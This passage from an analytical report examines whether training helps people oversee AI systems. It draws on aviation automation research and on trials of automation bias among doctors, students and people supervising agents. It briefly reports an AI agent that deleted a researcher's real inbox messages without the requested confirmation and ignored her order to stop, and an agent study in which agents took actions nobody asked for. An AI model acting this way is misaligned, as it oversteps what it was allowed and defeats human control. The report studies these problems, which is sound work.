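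People who oversee AI can't always make it wait while they think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. But although an airline can't make an aircraft wait in mid-air while the crew think, an employer can often decide in advance which actions an agent may take without permission.

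Some overseers also perform well. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without an AI model's predictions. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (2.3%). Only 12 of those 120 (10%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The airline pilots tested by Mosier and colleagues, by contrast, missed roughly half of the automation failures that affected their flight. The tasks are too different to compare directly, and the pathologists could look at the sample themselves, an advantage many overseers lack.

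Quiz-style teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also did well. They abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from its help, so trusting it too little was the more common mistake. But when several AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, they misled people more than 10% of the time. An overseer who checks one model's answer with another may therefore be falsely reassured.

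Evidence from ordinary medical practice is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They detected no difference between the clinical notes doctors wrote with and without its help. This suggests that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output, though it doesn't show that they would have caught its errors.

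### How much professional knowledge helps

Experience with automation did not protect pilots from complacency, but professional experience seems to help people who check an AI system's answers, to varying degrees.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the experiment with the largest effects. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

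| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion for a mammogram was wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as beginners but still misread most of those mammograms. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system and were often wrong, so the figures may not apply to hospitals.

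Other comparisons had similar results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong advice reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that seniority was much more protective in breast imaging, but this result comes from only 20 trainee radiologists. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%.

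Overseeing AI probably differs from flying with an autopilot in what people learn from experience. Pilots spend most of their autopilot hours watching it work, while radiologists with years of experience reading scans can reach their own answer and compare it with the AI's. However, this experience helps only if they actually work out their own answer. People, including physicians, became more deferential to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

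### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

These experiments varied people's knowledge of medicine or teaching, not their training in overseeing AI. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 is more relevant because all 44 physicians in it had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course covering what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as well as conventional medical sources, but they didn't have to. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups of 22. One group could see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations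 for three of the six patients.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

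The true effect of an error was probably larger than 14 points. The averages cover all six patients, but ChatGPT's advice contained errors for only three of them. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the average score on the affected patients by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and its errors can't have misled the rest.

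Lack of time doesn't obviously explain the result. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient, far longer than the Asiana crew had to notice their falling speed. They also had other sources to check. Extra time and other sources make a job safer only if people use them to check answers.

The trial was small, took place in one country, and used written cases instead of real patients. In the group given flawed advice, half of the recommendations contained errors, far more than anyone would accept from a medical product. If errors were rarer, doctors might catch a smaller share of them because they would have less reason to look, though the total harm could still be lower.

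For Premise 4, the more important limit is that every participant had taken the course. The trial shows that a substantial bias remained after 20 hours of training, but without an untrained group it can't show how much bias the training removed. The trained physicians lost 14 points overall. Untrained physicians might have lost 28, which would mean the course halved the loss, or the same 14, which would mean it had no effect.

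In a companion trial of 58 physicians, those who could use GPT-4o averaged 71% and those with only conventional online resources averaged 43%, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers took part. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement for a talk, credits this improvement to an AI literacy intervention. But *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that all the participants had already received AI training. The comparison therefore shows how much trained physicians gain from having the model, but not how much of that gain, if any, came from the training.

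### Trials that randomise warnings and lessons

Several teams have compared AI users who received some instruction with others who didn't, though most of the lessons were very short.

The clearest success is a brief warning about political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested it with 3,208 Americans, who talked with an LLM instructed to change their views. Some participants first read that people can prompt LLMs to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 48% and did not significantly lower their trust in AI in general.

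This is a large effect for a warning of a few sentences, similar to the effect of telling pilots about HOLD or MCAS. People learned something specific the system might do, and the system then did it. But the researchers measured how much people's views shifted, not whether people could tell good arguments from bad ones. A warning that made people ignore all of the model's output would also score well on this measure.

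In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 school students in Estonia to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. They then had the students solve eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

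| | Longer text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The small fall in accepted errors could easily be chance, but the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. Since right and wrong recommendations were equally common, the students who had read more made slightly more mistakes overall about when to trust ChatGPT. The longer text seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

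The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit, though. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a 27-percentage-point fall in accepted errors to a 13-point rise. The students also spent only about four minutes on the text, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a proper course.

General calls for scepticism have done no better. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two image classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. They told some participants to question every piece of AI advice. The instruction hardly affected how people used the advice, and it tended to make their performance worse. Participants did trust the AI less as its advice got worse, so they were noticing errors, but the instruction didn't help them notice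 more.

### Lessons that include practice

A longer lesson with exercises had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils discussed common faults in LLM answers, predicted whether a prompt would get a useful response, tried it, and revised it if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with an LLM. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information.

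Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't. When attendees accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Attendees also judged the LLM's answers more accurately and got modestly higher final scores. Unlike the Estonian text, the workshop didn't make pupils significantly more likely to reject good prompts.

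This is encouraging because the pupils improved on problems they had not rehearsed. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils who attended still accepted half of the poor prompts.

Another course changed how people used the AI without improving their decisions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied the tendency of LLMs to agree with users. Sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness in a survival scenario, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final answer. All watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned this tendency. Thirty-two of them, chosen at random, then learned specific ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism,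 while the other 28 got general advice on writing prompts.

After the specific training, GPT-4o was much less likely to repeat a user's mistaken item at the same place in the ranking, but just as likely to include it somewhere. People's final rankings were no more accurate. Because both groups had watched the first video, the experiment compares two kinds of training and doesn't show how either compares with no training.

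### Why practice needs feedback

Pilots in the Dutch engine-failure experiment learned from seeing what the aircraft did. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from an AI system's mistakes in the same way. Participants answered difficult questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM. The researchers had told the LLM to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

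Experience with a consistently wrong assistant helped participants only when they found out the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed the wrong assistant 21% of the time and a consistently helpful one 67% of the time. Without it, they followed the wrong one 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

This supports Premise 4 in jobs like the doctor's, where the correct answer often arrives late or not at all. It also suggests that a course could add the missing answers, because a trainer who sets the problems knows them. However, the participants had to learn that an assistant was always wrong. A real overseer has the harder task of finding the few wrong answers from a system that is usually right. Jones and colleagues also measured reliance within one short session, so we don't know whether the lesson would last.

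### People who supervise agents

None of these trials taught people to supervise agents, but other studies show how people do without training. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a defect that passed them. Participants readily caught the defects that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

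In earlier interviews, people said they checked an agent's work less after it had done well for a while. One said that an AI system's invented citation "snapped me out of it". Pilots become complacent in the same way. An error restores people's vigilance only if it is obvious enough for them to notice.

Yan tested something closer to the office worker's job. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or rejected each action themselves. For others, an AI model reviewed the actions. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

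People who set rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. The published figures imply that they blocked about 40%, compared with about 54% for the AI reviewer and 60% for people who reviewed every action. The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the agent asked. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

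Even people who saw every action approved roughly two in five of the actions that nobody had asked for. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome an action they hadn't thought of. The participants also had nothing real at stake. But they had only 18 decisions to make, and someone who supervises an agent all day might pay less attention to each one.

Better displays have not solved the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in an agent's record of its steps. An interface designed after that finding spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

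### AI literacy and overconfidence

An overseer who knows their own limits can ask for help, so a course might be worthwhile if it improved people's judgement of their own performance. The evidence so far is discouraging. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 problems from a law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A further study with 452 people found the same pattern, even though participants could earn money by judging their scores correctly.

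Fernandes and colleagues measured people's existing AI literacy and did not teach them about AI. Confident people may be more drawn to learning about AI, so we can't conclude that a course would make anyone overconfident. But it would be unwise to assume that a course would correct overconfidence.

People's reports of what they have learned are no substitute for a test. The Estonian students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, yet they used it no better. In the French school, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved or performed. This makes it hard to interpret studies such as *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), in which people who played the part of an LLM in training reported higher AI literacy than a control group. Trust in AI fell in both groups. Ayre, Taba and colleagues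 tested short lessons on 592 Australians in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, but measured whether they intended to ask ChatGPT health questions, not whether they could spot a bad answer.

### Which jobs fit Premise 4

Premise 4 is most plausible when the overseer can't do the work, errors stay hidden and the AI system acts before anyone has checked it. Examples include a manager who can't program but accepts an agent's code, and an office worker whose agent handles hundreds of emails and payments, if approving them has become routine. These people have less knowledge and information for spotting errors than a pilot, who has spent years learning to fly and can compare the automation's behaviour with several instruments. With the same amount of training, they could well fail more often than pilots, and the argument needs this strong version of the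 premise.

The premise is least plausible for a specialist who makes a limited number of reversible decisions and can examine the evidence directly. The AI's errors rarely misled the pathologists. A specialist can also form an opinion on every case before looking at the AI's answer, so they don't have to notice which cases look suspicious. Pilots can't do the equivalent because they would have to work out the automation's next move continuously for hours.

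The doctor with a chatbot falls somewhere in between, with medical knowledge and usually enough time. But the physicians in Pakistan had both, as well as 20 hours of AI training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Premise 4 is reasonable for a doctor who reads the AI's answer first and has many patients waiting, but much weaker for one who reaches a diagnosis independently and investigates any disagreement with the AI.

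These judgements rest on the features of each job, because nobody has tested pilots and AI overseers on comparable problems after equal training. The milder version of the premise, that an hour of training prevents no larger a share of failures for AI overseers than for pilots, is also unproven. Results from trials with AI users vary widely. In one, a warning halved the effect of political persuasion, while in another, a text led students to reject good advice. Most of the trials gave minutes of instruction to people who weren't professional overseers, and hardly any checked whether the effect lasted past that day.

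## What a training duty for AI overseers would need

Aviation's other safeguards catch many of the errors that training doesn't prevent. An employer that copied only the training would leave its overseers without most of those safeguards.

### What protects a flight besides training

The FAA must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA's proposed standards for autopilots and related systems covered their performance, protection against failures, alerts and what they display to the crew. *N 8110.118*, an FAA notice on certification, also covers the failure modes and mode displays of the autopilot and autothrottle.

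If a design turns out to be unsafe, the FAA can order airlines to change it. On several 737 models, one wrong reading from the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, could put the autothrottle into its landing mode too early. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2014) required airlines to install new or reworked autothrottle computers. Training pilots to watch for the problem would have protected only the crews who noticed it in time.

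Alerts can help even when a pilot has stopped checking. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2009) describes their purpose as getting the crew's attention and informing them of conditions and events they need to know about. But several alerts at once can be hard to sort out. Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'* reports that, during the investigations of the two 737 MAX accidents, the NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that design assessments account for how pilots are likely to respond to multiple alerts.

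Procedures give the second pilot a definite job. In 2003 the FAA emphasised the name "pilot monitoring" over "pilot not flying", because it describes what the pilot is supposed to do. According to ACT ARC, errors in monitoring the flight path happen daily, and crews and controllers correct them. But the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that crews sometimes skip steps in procedures because they are too busy, or because nothing bad seems to happen when they do.

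US airline pilots must also have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. This keeps their handling skills fresh but doesn't test whether they can notice that the automation is in the wrong mode.

Finally, airlines learn from incidents. They collect pilots' reports, flight recorder data and line auditors' notes, and ACT ARC wants them to use the errors they find in their training courses. One crew's confusing mode change can then become a simulator exercise for other crews. Most AI overseers probably have nothing similar. If an office worker catches an agent paying a false invoice, people who oversee the same agent at other companies may never hear about it.

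### Training now, simpler automation later

In Recommendation 2, the working group calls for better training and procedures to reduce mode confusion in the near term. In the longer term, it wants manufacturers to reduce the number and complexity of modes, give pilots clearer feedback when a mode changes, and make failures and automatic reversions easier to interpret.

Training comes first because many existing aircraft would still be flying ten or more years later. But the group warned that training and procedures might not be enough as airspace became more complex. Its 1996 predecessor had made recommendations on the same problem, but with few exceptions the modes had not become simpler since.

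The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 shows how much a complex design can leave for trainers to teach. According to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005), researchers found that 289 rules governed the transitions between its vertical modes, and that the training material documented fewer than half of them. Removing some of the rules would help crews more than adding the missing ones to the course, because few pilots would remember the right rule when they needed it.

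After Asiana 214, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA for changes to both training and design. On training, it wanted Boeing to explain the 777's autothrottle modes better and to demonstrate when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also wanted an expert panel to identify the best ways to teach automation. On design, it made two recommendations:

- **A review of the 777.** The FAA should examine how the aircraft's automation controls airspeed, then use the results to help manufacturers make existing and future systems more intuitive.
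- **A low-energy alert.** A panel of specialists should develop requirements for an alert that takes account of the aircraft's situation.

The FAA gave the second task to an existing panel, the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, which responded with *Low Energy Alerting* (2021). The panel defined low energy as being slow and close to the ground without enough thrust to continue safely. Under the existing rules, the stall warning could be the first required alert in this condition. The Asiana aircraft had an earlier low-speed caution, which the rules did not require, but the panel thought an even earlier or more compelling alert might have improved the crew's chances.

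The panel unanimously proposed a rule requiring a timely low-airspeed alert, alone or with automatic protection, for aircraft in a normal landing configuration. The rule would apply whether a pilot or the autopilot was flying, but only to new designs and major changes to old ones. The panel had already reported on these alerts in 2011 and 2013, but no new operational requirement had followed.

The FAA's web page on the proposal, *Low Energy Alerting Final Report* (2021), still listed it as "Open" in December 2025, more than 12 years after the crash. The outcome of the 777 review is less clear.

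### Showing what the automation will do next

Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposes giving pilots better feedback through an "interpreter" display that airlines could add to existing cockpits. It would show in a simple graphic what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. For example, a pilot in VNAV ALT might see a line continuing level past the top of descent, without having to remember what the abbreviation means.

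Mumaw reports that a handful of experimental redesigns had reduced pilots' confusion, but that the newest airliners had changed little. He blames economics, because manufacturers want pilots to be able to fly a new model on an existing type rating and want to avoid training costs and the risk of certification delays. Training rules can therefore discourage better design, since a clearer but unfamiliar display may require airlines to retrain their crews. Mumaw's own display had undergone only initial evaluation, so its effect on errors in service is unknown.

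AI providers have less reason to leave the problem to trainers. An airliner may fly for decades with the same displays, but a provider can change an agent's interface in a software update. For instance, it could make the agent list every planned payment and wait for approval. The experiment on agents' records of their steps showed that better displays won't solve everything, but a training duty shouldn't make overseers compensate for flaws that a provider could fix within weeks.

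### Three possible duties

A regulator could require overseers to have a general briefing, instruction on the system they oversee with practice on its errors, or authorisation that depends on repeated performance tests. The EU's current literacy duty is close to a general briefing, while its future rule on competent overseers is broad enough to support either of the stricter requirements.

The costs in the table are illustrative. They assume a one-hour briefing, a one-day course and a week's work to prepare the practice cases.

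| | General briefing | Instruction and practice | Authorisation by repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures it could reduce | Not knowing about common faults, such as invented sources | Missing the kinds of error the overseer has practised, or responding badly to them | The same, plus lapses in checking and skills that fade between courses |
| Failures it would leave | Errors particular to the system, and lapses in checking | New or rare errors, and lapses in checking that return over time | Errors too new or too rare to test |
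| Staff time for ten overseers | 10 hours | 80 hours, plus 40 to prepare cases | 120 hours, plus time to run the tests and cover for people who fail |
| How an inspector could check compliance | Attendance records and a short quiz | A comparison of the practice cases with the system's known errors | Test results, including false alarms, or new cases that the inspector supplies |

A briefing works best if it names a specific danger, as the warning about political persuasion did, and tells people what to do about it. A general instruction to be sceptical did little good in the trials described earlier.

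Instruction on a particular system can go further by using that system's real errors. The office worker could practise on 20 of the agent's past tasks, including some where it made errors such as paying an invoice twice or reporting a failed payment as complete. The trainer would give the right answer after each task, because the job itself often doesn't provide that feedback.

Work on pilot training suggests other skills to teach overseers. Billman et al. (2025) describe a NASA tutorial in which pilots learn to monitor by forming an expectation and then testing it. An overseer could do the same by noting the supplier and amount they expect before opening the agent's proposed payment. ACT ARC also wants pilots to learn when deviations are most likely during a flight and to practise stepping in. For the office worker, the risky moments might include the first payment to a new supplier and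 any change of bank details.

An employer can't write a training course for overseers unless it knows how the AI system fails. The employer can collect errors from its own use, but the provider sees many more, so a training duty on employers would work better if providers also had to share known failures.

Under the strictest duty, people who failed a test could not approve the AI's decisions alone until they had retrained and passed. The employer would also learn from the test how many errors its overseers miss, which it can't learn from attendance records. If only one person fails, that person may need more practice, but if most of them fail, the job is probably too hard.

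### The case for a light duty

Strict duties would be hard on small employers. The European Union notes in its 2026 amendment that most companies there are small or medium-sized, and that most of these are at the smaller end. A florist with four employees that uses a chatbot to draft social media posts has nobody to write practice cases, and a clumsy sentence would do it little harm. If each added hour of training helps less than the one before, a short briefing may also give the florist most of the benefit.

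Inexpensive online training can also work. *Training Monitoring Skills in Helicopter Pilots* (Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet, 2014) tested e-learning as a way to improve crews' monitoring. Training of this kind has improved pilots' knowledge and their behaviour in a simulator. But the paper described research on such courses as nearly nonexistent, so employers shouldn't expect too much from them.

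A strict duty could even backfire. An employer facing a fine for untrained staff might buy the cheapest course that issues a certificate, then use the certificate to justify relaxing other checks. The EU amendment instead calls for the Commission and member states to offer training and information, which spreads part of the cost over taxpayers.

These arguments are convincing for low-risk uses but much weaker when an overseer's approval can deprive someone of a job, a loan or a correct diagnosis. The employer pays for the training, but a missed error often harms somebody else, so employers may spend too little unless the law requires more.

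Company size is also a poor guide to risk. A two-person recruitment agency that uses AI to reject applicants can do more harm than a large company that uses it to summarise meetings. A duty based on how a company uses AI would exempt the florist but still cover the agency, which might need help paying for the training.

### Testing overseers with inserted errors

Suppose an insurer uses AI to assess claims, and ten overseers each check 40 assessments a day. To test whether a new course helps, the insurer gives it to five of them, chosen at random. It then replaces one assessment in every 50 with a version that contains a known error. Someone removes each inserted error before it can affect a customer.

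If the course raises the share of errors that overseers catch from 70% to 90%, how many inserted errors would it take to detect the improvement? A standard formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where n is the number of errors per group and p̄ is the average of the two proportions. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, which limits the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With proportions of 0.7 and 0.9, the top of the fraction is about 2.46 and the bottom is 0.04, so each group needs about 62 inserted errors. Each overseer would see 13 of them in 650 assessments, which takes a little over three weeks.

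The formula treats every error as an independent trial, but one careless overseer can account for many of the misses. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the insurer needs about 136 errors per group. At 13 errors per person, that means 11 overseers in each group, more than the insurer employs in total.

Deciding whether to authorise one person is a different problem, because the insurer compares that person with a fixed standard. It could insert 36 errors and pass anyone who misses no more than five. An overseer who catches 90% of errors in the long run would pass about 85% of the time, and one who catches 70% about 2% of the time. People should be able to retake the test, because it would fail about one in seven of the overseers who catch 90% of errors.

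The insurer must also count how often people reject correct assessments, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. The Estonian trial showed that a course can make people more inclined to reject assessments.

A small company with one overseer who checks ten cases a day would need 180 working days to insert 36 errors at a rate of one per 50 cases. By then, the provider might have replaced the model. The company could put all 36 errors into one afternoon's test, but the overseer would expect them. It might be better for a trade association or the provider to supply test cases and pool the results from many companies that use the same system. Pooled results could show whether a course works, but not whether a particular person is competent.

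A 90% detection rate may be too low for errors that could do serious harm. But to be 95% confident that an overseer misses fewer than 1% of errors, the insurer would need the overseer to catch about 299 in a row. An overall score can also obscure the fact that an overseer misses one kind of error entirely. If a tenth of the inserted errors are forged receipts, an overseer who never spots a forgery but catches everything else will score 90%. The insurer should report the most dangerous kinds of error separately, even if it has too few of them to draw firm conclusions.

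### Why the test may flatter overseers

People are likely to do better on inserted errors than on real ones. At one in 50, inserted errors may be far more common than the AI's own mistakes, and people look harder when they find errors often. Overseers who know about the test may also be more careful during it, as pilots may be when an auditor sits behind them. Invented errors could also be more obvious than the ones the AI makes, so the insurer should reuse real errors where it can.

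Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020), in *Monitoring for Flight Path Management*, told airline pilots' representatives that nobody can sustain attention on the flight path for a whole period of duty. An overseer who does well on Monday morning may not do well at the end of a long shift, so the insurer should spread the errors over the whole working day.

The insurer could have specialists re-examine a random sample of approved assessments to check whether tests with inserted errors overstate how well overseers perform. If overseers catch 90% of inserted errors but only half of the real ones, the insurer should rely on the second figure.

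An employer could also keep inserting errors indefinitely. The extra vigilance would then be part of the ordinary job, so it would matter less that the test caused it. But overseers would spend time on planted errors and might come to distrust correct answers.

### When a model update should lead to retraining

A provider may update its model several times a year, and retraining everyone each time would be wasteful. The employer can instead keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and run the new version on them before its staff start using it. What it does next should depend on what has changed:

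- If the new version makes the same kinds of error, no more often and in the same situations, a short notice is enough.
- If it makes a new kind of error, overseers should practise on examples before they use it.
- If it can take new actions or shows overseers different information, they should retrain and pass a new test first. An agent that used to draft payments and can now make them is a clear case.

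A test set can miss changes, so the employer should also retest its overseers if later audits find that more errors are getting through. It should keep testing them even after an update makes the AI more accurate, because they may respond by checking less.

Someone other than the provider should decide which updates require retraining. The omission of MCAS from 737 MAX training shows the risk of relying on the manufacturer's judgement. But if every change to the screen required a new course, providers, like aircraft manufacturers, would have a reason to keep a confusing design.

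### If trained overseers still miss too much

Before testing overseers, an employer should decide how many missed errors it can accept. Otherwise it may be tempted to settle for whatever the test shows. If overseers still exceed that limit after good training, more of the same training is unlikely to be the best remedy.

Suppose the insurer's AI makes 10,000 assessments a year and 1% of them are wrong.

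| Situation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Overseers catch 70% | 30 |
| Better training raises this to 90% | 10 |
| A better model makes half as many errors, and overseers still catch 70% | 15 |
| A second overseer independently catches 70% of all errors | 9 |

The result for the second overseer holds only if the two overseers catch errors independently. If both see the AI's answer first, they may well miss the same errors. The insurer would do better to have one of them assess the claim without the AI and then investigate any disagreement. A better model might not reduce the number of missed errors either, because overseers might relax. If they caught only 40% of its 50 errors, 30 would get through, the same as before.

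The insurer can also reduce the harm from errors that nobody catches. It could hold large payments for a day, let customers appeal quickly to a person, or allow the AI to approve claims but never reject them. Smaller caseloads would give overseers more time to look at the evidence. If the remaining errors exceed the limit, the insurer should stop using the AI for those claims until it has a safer system.
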